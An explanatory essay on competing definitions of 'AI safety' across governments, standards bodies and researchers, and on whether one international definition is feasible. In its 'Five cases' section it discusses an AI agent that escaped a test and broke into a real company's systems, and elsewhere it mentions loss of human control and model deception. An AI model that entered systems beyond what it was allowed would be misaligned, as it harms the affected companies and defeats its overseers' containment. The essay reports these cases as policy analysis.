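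Specialists interviewed for Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed that AI security means protecting models from threats such as hacking and theft, but they disagreed about "safety". Some used the word only for reliability, while others included biased decisions and faked videos.

### Why institutes dropped the word

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023 to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but also quoted Kyle's promise that its work "won't change".

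Those two statements conflict if Sunak's description was accurate. They make more sense if the institute had never done much work on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Kyle gave a similar explanation in a written statement to the UK Parliament, adding that the department dealt with bias and free speech elsewhere. Some people were not reassured, and The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* includes criticism from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

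The new name is narrower than the institute's work. The institute launched its Alignment Project grants five months after adopting the name. Lin and colleagues would class most of the research they fund as safety, since a badly aligned model can do harm without an attacker. British officials now use "AI security" for severe risks, both deliberate and accidental.

The American institute changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" puts dangers that testers can measure now ahead of those that future systems might bring. The centre was also given tasks that have little to do with safety in any of the four meanings, such as assessing international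 competition in AI and helping to ensure that the United States dominates technical standards.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both had a point, because the centre kept testing models before release, but the government's stated reasons for having it had changed.

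The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. A year earlier, its founders had described their institutes as technical organisations that aimed to "advance AI safety". The new name refers to measurement, evaluation and science, and MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports that it reflected a "re-focus" on developing methods for testing. Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The word "measurement" suits a group whose members disagree about safety, because they can measure how a model behaves without deciding whether the behaviour is acceptable.

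The *International AI Safety Report* has kept the old word and uses it more broadly than the renamed institutes do. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition counted the prevention of deliberate misuse as part of safety. The 2026 edition deals only with general-purpose AI and sorts its risks into three groups:

- malicious use, including crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons
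- malfunctions, including unreliable systems and loss of human control
- systemic risks, including lost jobs and people's growing dependence on AI for their own decisions.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report narrows its scope to what it calls emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops the 2025 edition's separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Its scope is still broader than the catastrophic meaning, because it includes job losses, which don't threaten human survival, but it is narrower than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and was also one of Dalrymple's co-authors, so a scientist's name on a document doesn't show which meaning it uses.

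### "Super intelligence" in Washington

The American government has since changed its term for the technology itself. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" on their websites and in letters, reports and policy documents.

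The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "super intelligence" the existing legal definition of "artificial intelligence", which covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. The new term therefore includes programs that recommend films, at least in federal correspondence.

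The law firm Arnold & Porter advised clients that the order changes no statute and places no duties on companies. Its *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that a change to the definition could matter more. A narrower or broader definition could change which products existing laws cover. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a change for Congress to consider, but the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public.

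Agencies have adopted the new words quickly. *Super intelligence* (2017), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the agency's old AI page under a new title. The National Science Foundation's *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major funder of "SI research". NIST's testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name was in use by 12 October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported plans to transfer three of the centre's senior officials.

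The centre has changed its name more than its subject matter. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft document, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra help that AI gives someone with a task, such as making a weapon, compared with what they could do without it. Safety institutes have studied uplift since they opened. The staffing problems described in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) probably matter more than the name. In early November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

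TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the new term still causes confusion in discussions of safety because it clashes with researchers' older use of "superintelligence". Many researchers would take a programme on the safety of super intelligence to be about preventing human extinction, while an American official could use the same phrase for a programme on faulty chatbots.

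### One word in Chinese

In Chinese, *anquan* means both safety and security. A hard hat is an *anquan* hat, and national security is *guojia anquan*. A translator can use the word for both names of Britain's institute, which would hide Kyle's change. German and Spanish also have one common word for both ideas. The bigger difference is in what the Chinese government includes under the term.

Translators of official Chinese documents have to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. In 2024 a national standards committee, TC260, published two documents with *anquan* in their Chinese titles. English versions call one the "AI Safety Governance Framework" and usually call the other, a set of rules for chatbots, "basic security requirements".

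The chatbot requirements list 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as text that encourages people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity and social stability. The second is discrimination, for example by sex, age or health. The other three are commercial offences (such as revealing trade secrets), violations of individuals' rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

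Developers had to write at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of them. It also had to answer at least 95 per cent of a sample of acceptable questions, including some about China's political system and history, so a company couldn't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

Sovereignty is the other main theme. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in another country's internal affairs and social system. A Chinese official could therefore see an American chatbot that criticises one-party rule as an *anquan* problem, even if the chatbot works as its developer intended.

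*Anquan* covers more than censorship. The 2024 framework also warned that AI might one day escape human control. A second version, published in September 2025, put more emphasis on that danger and on how AI could help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Western scientists concerned about catastrophes worry about much the same dangers, which helps explain how Chinese and American researchers could agree on common problems in Singapore.

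### Five cases

The table applies these definitions to five cases. The answers are inferences, and the people who wrote the definitions might dispute a few.

| Case | Any harm | Catastrophic harm | Safety engineering | Unintended harm | Chinese official use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool | Yes | No | Usually not, as it threatens no lives or critical assets | Yes, unless the bias is deliberate | Yes |
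| Instructions for a pathogen | Yes | Yes | No, this is misuse | No, if a user tricked the model | Yes |
| An AI agent that enters a real company's systems during a test | Yes | As a warning sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen model weights | Yes, if someone could do harm with them | Yes, if the model is dangerous enough | Only if the theft creates a hazard | No, this is security | Yes |
| Online political dissent | No | No | No | No | Yes, if officials think it threatens stability |

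The runaway agent comes closest to a case everyone agrees on. Its developer didn't want it to break in, the test had failed to contain it, and a more capable agent might have done far more damage. For the company it broke into, it was also a security breach. Even the White House, which avoids the word "safety" in the centre's name, got six companies to promise in its September accord that models would not hack or access systems "in unintended ways", as Arnold & Porter summarise it.

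The pathogen case shows why the British had some reason to prefer "security". Lin and colleagues would classify a terrorist's tricks as a security problem, and Khlaaf and West wouldn't call them a safety hazard either. Yet most people expect an AI safety institute to test for them among the first things it does. An institute that took the engineering meaning of "safety" literally would leave that testing to someone else.

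Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition covers research on preventing the theft of model weights if the aim is to keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but not if the aim is only to protect a company's trade secrets, even though the security measures might be identical.

Compromise would be hardest on dissent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list surveillance and damage to democracy among the harms that safety research should reduce, so they would object to a government using AI to find its critics. Chinese regulators could see the critics' posts as the danger. If a chatbot helped someone organise a protest, British and Chinese scientists in the same laboratory might disagree about whether it had failed a safety test.

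## Should there be one international definition of AI safety?

British and Chinese scientists in a shared laboratory would have less to argue about if their governments had already agreed on what AI safety means. Supporters of a single international definition expect it to help regulators and buyers of AI as well. Governments could probably agree on the wording, because engineers have used a suitable definition for decades, but they would find it much harder to agree on what that definition forbids.

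### What a shared definition could do

Suppose three countries each certify the same medical chatbot as safe. The first checked only that the chatbot wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. The second also measured how often it recommended a dangerous dose, and the third also compared the advice it gave to men and women. A hospital in a fourth country sees "safe" on all three certificates and can't tell which testers looked for the problem it cares about. If the countries defined safety by the same list of harms, their testers would look for the same problems, but they might still get different results unless they also agreed on a detailed test method.

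Countries can also save companies money by accepting one another's tests, a practice trade officials call mutual recognition. This is easier when a label means roughly the same thing in both places, but the meanings don't have to match exactly. The EU and the United States have different rules for organic food, for instance on antibiotics, but in 2012 they agreed to accept each other's organic labels, except on products where the difference mattered.

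A definition could settle which research a joint laboratory does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a field influence who works together, how researchers judge one another's work and which experts take part in political debates. If "AI safety" covers only catastrophes, a specialist in biased software may never be appointed to the committee that chooses the laboratory's projects.

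A definition might also stop developers from calling weak practices safe. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", their term for keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing its meaning. In cybersecurity, for example, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether its staff notice and respond. AI developers use "red-teaming" to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model and then adjusting its safeguards. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe for a particular job in a hospital or an army.

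Khlaaf and West argue that Google DeepMind's framework, for example, takes its target from the safety case itself, so the company sets its own pass mark. They worry that military officials will see familiar terms, assume the usual standards apply, and approve systems that don't meet them.

They also think loose usage has damaged the reputation of the word "safety". In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He called for building things such as reliable power plants, though their reliability is largely the result of safety engineering.

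The complaint is convincing, but a new definition might not solve the problem. The engineers' definition that Khlaaf and West prefer has been in an international guide since the 1990s, so developers could already have followed it. The organic label works because farmers who use it without certification break the law. An international definition of AI safety would need similar legal backing, at least in the countries where companies sell their models.

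### Habli's definition, clause by clause

The most carefully explained candidate comes from Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", which is close to the engineers' definition with AI added. A second version replaces "freedom from" with "protection from", because people have to build safeguards and keep adjusting them. An AI tool that helps a hospital read scans illustrates each part of the definition.

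**AI.** Habli borrows a broad description of AI as machines doing what people normally need intelligence to do, and focuses on two difficulties with the current technology. The hospital wants to "find disease early", but the developers have to train the tool on something more specific, such as matching old diagnoses, and the two goals may differ. The developers also can't fully explain how the tool reaches its answers.

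The safety of a medical AI tool depends on the scanner and software it is used with, the staff who use it, and the pressure they are under. A tool that is safe when two doctors check its work may be dangerous in a clinic that bought it because it was short of doctors.

Habli takes "caused by" to include indirect causes. If a doctor makes the final decision after reading bad advice from an AI tool, the tool and the people who chose its training data have still contributed to the harm.

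Engineers first defined harm as physical injury and damage to property, and later added psychological and environmental harm. Habli also includes discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Habli treats unintended harm as a safety incident and malicious harm as a security event. Some intended harm is neither, such as a surgeon's incision.

**Risk.** The usual formula multiplies how likely a harm is by how severe it would be. Suppose the tool misses a minor fracture in 1 of every 100 scans, which costs the patient 5 extra days of pain, and misses a cancer in 1 of every 10,000, which costs 10 years of life. The fractures come to 0.05 days per scan and the cancers to about 0.37, so the rarer mistake is the bigger risk. Habli warns that such figures depend on judgment, because nobody knows exactly how good the training data are or how people will use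 the tool. (The example also treats a day of pain as equal to a day of life, which many patients would dispute.)

Before a risk can be called unacceptable, somebody has to decide who may accept it and what they should compare it with. Habli thinks the people affected, or regulators they trust, should take part in the decision. Patients with no other clinic nearby may accept a tool that patients in a large city would refuse.

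Nobody can prove that a system is free from unacceptable risk, so developers can only show how confident they are and why. Habli recommends doing this with a safety case, because critics can examine its evidence and assumptions.

The definition works well for the hospital but less well for frontier models. Habli notes that developers of these models often avoid naming a purpose, and that the organisations using them can't see enough of the model to estimate the risk. The word "use" is also too narrow if an agent can escape during a test, before anyone has deployed it. Governments could fix that by adding "development" to the definition, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini do.

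The boundary between safety and security is harder to define. Habli, like Lin and colleagues, draws it by whether harm is intended, so much of what safety institutes test for falls under security. Habli also complains of an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats". This complaint may put off researchers who work on those threats, although his wording covers them, since human extinction would be a harm.

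### Why a definition might fail

Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) says that "states will never fully align on a single definition of AI safety." One reason is political. Canada, the United States, Britain and the EU based their policies on levels of risk, but they defined the levels differently and gave developers different duties. China paid more attention to sovereignty and social stability. The other reason is that standards and tests change as the science develops. Since that article appeared, the American government has removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, so agreement now looks even less likely.

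The word "fully" makes the claim easy to defend, because few international agreements depend on countries agreeing completely. Chatham House also thinks countries can cooperate without a single definition. Scientists from 30 countries had just contributed to an interim report on the safety of advanced AI that didn't require one.

A more serious danger is a definition that everyone accepts because it doesn't commit anyone to anything. British and Chinese officials could agree to Habli's definition and then interpret "harm" and "unacceptable" as they do now. This could be worse than having no definition, because a company could advertise that its model met the international definition of safety after getting approval in a country whose regulator tolerated almost any risk.

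The wording could also favour whoever had the most influence over it. The American government might want to limit safety to dangers that testers can demonstrate today, such as help with cyberattacks. The Chinese government might want to include threats to social stability. Neither would have much reason to mention chatbots that give bad medical advice in Swahili, though these could matter more to a country that imports all its AI. Large companies might prefer a definition that required expensive tests. If each model needed $5 million of testing to count as safe, Google could easily afford it, but a start-up in Nairobi might have to close.

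The objection that the science moves too fast for a definition is weaker. A definition that listed today's tests would soon be out of date, but the engineers' definition has lasted through decades of new machines because it doesn't mention any of them. Governments could keep the definition general and revise the tests separately.

### How governments agreed on "AI system"

The closest precedent is a recommendation that the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted on 22 May 2019. It contained the OECD's AI Principles and defined an "AI system". By July 2021, 46 governments had adopted it, according to White & Case's *AI Watch*. The G20, which includes China, based its own AI principles on the OECD's, but China has not joined the OECD recommendation.

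OECD members approved a revised definition in November 2023. The table shows the main changes.

| 2019 | 2023 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives are "human-defined" | Objectives may be "explicit or implicit" | A system can learn goals that nobody wrote down |
| Systems make predictions, recommendations or decisions | "Content" added | To make clear that systems producing text, images and video count |
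| "Real or virtual" environments | "Physical or virtual" environments | Clarity, and consistency with other international texts |
| Systems operate with varying levels of autonomy | Different systems vary in autonomy, and in how much they adapt after release | The old wording could suggest a single system whose autonomy changed |

The OECD acknowledged that experts find it hard to agree on such definitions. It also wanted its text to match the ones that the EU and Japan were preparing. The timing helped because EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, and IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that the new wording would inform it. Karathanasis noted that the European Parliament's proposal lacked four terms in the OECD text: "infer", "input", "content" and "adaptiveness". The final law includes all four ideas. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty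 on AI uses almost the same definition.

American law still follows the 2019 version, so President Trump's "super intelligence" order kept the reference to goals people set. A lawyer could argue that the definition excludes a system pursuing a goal it acquired by accident, although many safety researchers worry most about such systems.

Agreement on the definition's wording didn't end the arguments about what it covers. The OECD (2024) published a memorandum in March 2024 to explain the revised definition. In February 2025 the European Commission issued guidance on distinguishing AI from ordinary software, which excluded some simple forecasting programs from the definition of AI.

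This precedent shows that dozens of governments can agree on a technical term and that legislators will copy it. It is weaker evidence that governments could agree on "safety", because calling a program unsafe is already a criticism, whereas a government can accept that a program is an AI system without approving or banning it. Under the OECD principles, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks, but the recommendation defines "AI system" and leaves each government to decide what is unreasonable.

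### What counts as an AI incident?

The OECD came closer to defining safety in its work on accidents. Its experts held workshops in 2022, and it published *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* in May 2024. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, experts and government officials spent more than 18 months on the definitions.

They define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

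- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could cause such harm but hasn't yet. The experts also proposed definitions of a serious incident, a serious hazard and an AI disaster. Sean McGregor of the Digital Safety Research Institute, who helped with the drafting, called the result a "consensus definition".

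These definitions are proposals in an expert paper, so they have less authority than the definition of an AI system, which member governments approved. They also let each country decide which incidents and hazards to deal with. The third kind of harm depends partly on local law, so using software to identify protesters could count as an incident in one country and as routine police work in another.

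Countries that share a list of harms can still count incidents differently. Suppose that in each of two countries, AI agents enter other companies' computers without permission 40 times in a year and do damage in 10 of those cases. If the first country looks only for damage, it will record 10 incidents and 30 hazards. If the second treats each break-in as a violation of rights, it will record 40 incidents. Someone comparing the incident totals might wrongly conclude that the second country's companies were four times as careless.

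The definitions have still been useful. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* turns them into 29 criteria for describing an incident, while leaving governments free to decide how to respond. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts those reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. But the monitor misses incidents that companies keep out of the news. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines with a similar list of harms but a higher threshold for severity.

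China is outside the OECD, which is one reason to raise the matter at the United Nations, as Yoshua Bengio did in September 2026. The UN could start with the OECD's list and concentrate on the cases that countries would count differently.

### The standards bodies' slow vocabulary

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have members from both the United States and China. Their joint standards are voluntary, though laws and contracts often refer to them. Their main AI vocabulary, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, was published in 2022, four months before ChatGPT was released. That edition is still current, with corrections from December 2025. Its chapter on trustworthiness has separate headings for qualities such as robustness, reliability, controllability and fairness, but not for safety.

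ISO/IEC registered a project to add generative AI in October 2023. Members voted on a draft between August and November 2025, and a standards catalogue lists March 2027 as the planned publication date. If that date holds, the additions will come out more than four years after ChatGPT did. ISO/IEC began work on a second amendment in October 2025, before finishing the first.

The draft also shows how vague a compromise can be. ISO/IEC describes AI alignment as ensuring that the use and outcomes of AI are "aligned with the values and expectations of humans". Safety alignment is the part of this that puts safeguards into a system and its use. The description of alignment is circular, and the draft doesn't specify whose values count, so an American company and a Chinese ministry could both claim to follow it. The wording may improve before publication, but a committee of national bodies has little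 reason to reopen a question on which its members disagree.

### Narrower terms

Countries could leave "safety" undefined and agree on narrower terms instead, as they have done with terrorism. UN members began negotiating a general convention against terrorism in 2000, but disputes over the definition, including whether it should cover national liberation movements, have held it up ever since. Countries have still agreed on 19 narrower treaties and protocols, many of which ban particular acts such as hijacking an aircraft or taking hostages.

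Engineers are already defining safety for particular uses of AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is about equipment designed to prevent accidents, such as an automatic brake. It covers both brakes that contain AI and conventional brakes that stop a vehicle driven by AI. ISO/IEC is preparing more detailed guidance and plans to include advice on terminology. ISO/IEC's comment period for one part, a set of examples, closed in April 2026. ISO is also planning a vocabulary for road vehicles, where the main concern is dangerous behaviour caused by AI errors.

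These narrower definitions are easier to write because the purpose of a part such as a brake is clear, but they don't help much with a general-purpose chatbot. For frontier models, better terms to define would be "uplift", "deception" and "unauthorised access", each of which describes something testers can observe. A treaty could require companies to report unauthorised access without mentioning safety.

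### Agreeing on tests and thresholds

Another possibility is to agree on how to measure a danger, and perhaps on how much of it should trigger action. For example, countries could make drink-driving laws without first defining safe driving. Police around the world can measure the alcohol in a driver's blood in the same way, although some countries allow none and others have allowed up to 0.8 grams per litre.

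In a test for uplift from AI, suppose governments agree to be told about any model that raises beginners' success rate at a difficult laboratory task by more than 15 percentage points. Testers recruit 100 beginners and give half of them the model. Of the 50 without it, 5 succeed (10 per cent), and of the 50 with it, 15 succeed (30 per cent). The gain is 20 points, but with groups this small the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 35, so the testers can't be sure that the model exceeds the threshold. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 15.2 to 24.8, just above the threshold. Such a threshold is therefore of little use without a large testing budget.

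The choice of 15 points would also be political. Agreeing on a number could be harder than agreeing on a definition, because officials can't interpret a number to suit themselves. Even simple thresholds differ. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's 2025 law on frontier developers sets the threshold at 10²⁶.

Diplomats have only begun to work on this. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit organisation, reports on closed-door talks at its 2025 Athens Roundtable about how countries might establish "measurable and enforceable" thresholds. A year later, the Paris Declaration promised a common framework for evaluating models but no shared limits on risk, which suggests that test methods are easier to start with.

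### An institute to develop the vocabulary

In March 2026 Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, proposed an independent institute whose first task would be to create a shared "strategic grammar" for discussing AI development. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) describes an institute with 14 resident scholars and a budget of about $12 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spends on compute in six hours.

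Wallsten argues that alignment researchers, military strategists, company ethics teams and regulators all use "AI safety" for different problems, so people at summits and in legislatures misunderstand one another. He takes as his model RAND, which became an independent organisation in 1948. Over about 15 years, its researchers and others developed ideas such as second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Such terms let officials discuss which weapons would make war more or less likely.

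The scholars would study how companies and governments behave, so they wouldn't need access to companies' AI models. They would compare past attempts to govern technology, build mathematical models of AI competition and assess whether companies' safety frameworks change what the companies do. Wallsten would put the institute far from any capital and ask AI companies to fund most of a $250 million endowment that they could never take back. Donors would have no seats on the board and no veto.

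Wallsten acknowledges that RAND's belief that people act rationally contributed to serious mistakes in Vietnam, and that RAND had great influence without democratic oversight. RAND's theories suited a contest between two superpowers, whereas AI involves dozens of states and thousands of companies. Wallsten also accepts that existing bodies might be able to do the institute's work, or that AI might be too varied for one set of concepts. If the institute hadn't influenced any decisions after five years, Wallsten would redesign it or close it.

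The proposal would take little enough effort to be worth trying, but it probably overestimates how much of the disagreement is about words. Wallsten himself notes that Britain and the United States refused to sign the 2025 Paris summit declaration for opposite reasons. Britain thought it did too little about governance and security, and the United States thought it went too far towards regulation. Agreeing on terms wouldn't have reconciled them, because they wanted different things from the declaration.

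Another problem is that governments need to describe AI incidents to one another now. If the institute opened in 2027 and took as long as RAND did, its vocabulary would be ready in about 2042. The institute would be more useful for testing whether existing rules work, which could produce results within a few years.

### Does a research project need the definition first?

CERN was founded without a precise definition of its field. Its convention limits the laboratory to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and related work, but doesn't define "pure" or "fundamental". Physicists there have since studied particles that nobody had imagined in 1953. Scientists meeting in Singapore also agreed on priorities for AI safety research without first settling everything that "AI safety" should cover.

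A definition would do little to help a project choose its research. Suppose a laboratory with £100 million receives £400 million worth of proposals, on subjects from biased hiring software to machines escaping human control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would probably cover them all, so the committee would still have to refuse three-quarters of the funding requested. A definition limited to catastrophes would shorten the list but might drive away governments that cared more about present harms. With either definition, members would be arguing about how to spend the money, and it would be more honest to argue about that directly.

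A written remit could do this better. The founders could name the subjects the laboratory would start with, such as deception, uplift and durable unlearning, and reserve a share of the budget for each, with another share for ideas outside the list. Members could revise the remit every two or three years by a two-thirds vote. The founders would also need to specify what the laboratory would not do. If the remit excluded weapons research, for instance, some governments might accept closer cooperation on testing in return.

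The laboratory could then improve the narrower definitions through its research. It could start with a rough definition of deception, for example, and refine it much as countries refined the metre. Seventeen countries signed a treaty in 1875 that created an international bureau of weights and measures near Paris. The metre was then the length of a metal bar. As scientists found more exact methods, countries redefined it by the wavelength of light and then, in 1983, by the distance light travels in a set fraction of a second.

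How much deception to allow is a political choice, so the founders should not give that decision to the laboratory. Its scientists could then publish the same results for every member, even if Britain and China set different limits.

The laboratory would still need a separate rule on political dissent, because some members might want it to measure how often chatbots criticise a government. The founders could exclude such tests, as CERN excludes military work. Chinese regulators could continue to run them at home, and British scientists wouldn't have to help. If China refused to join on those terms, the other members would at least find out before they had built anything.
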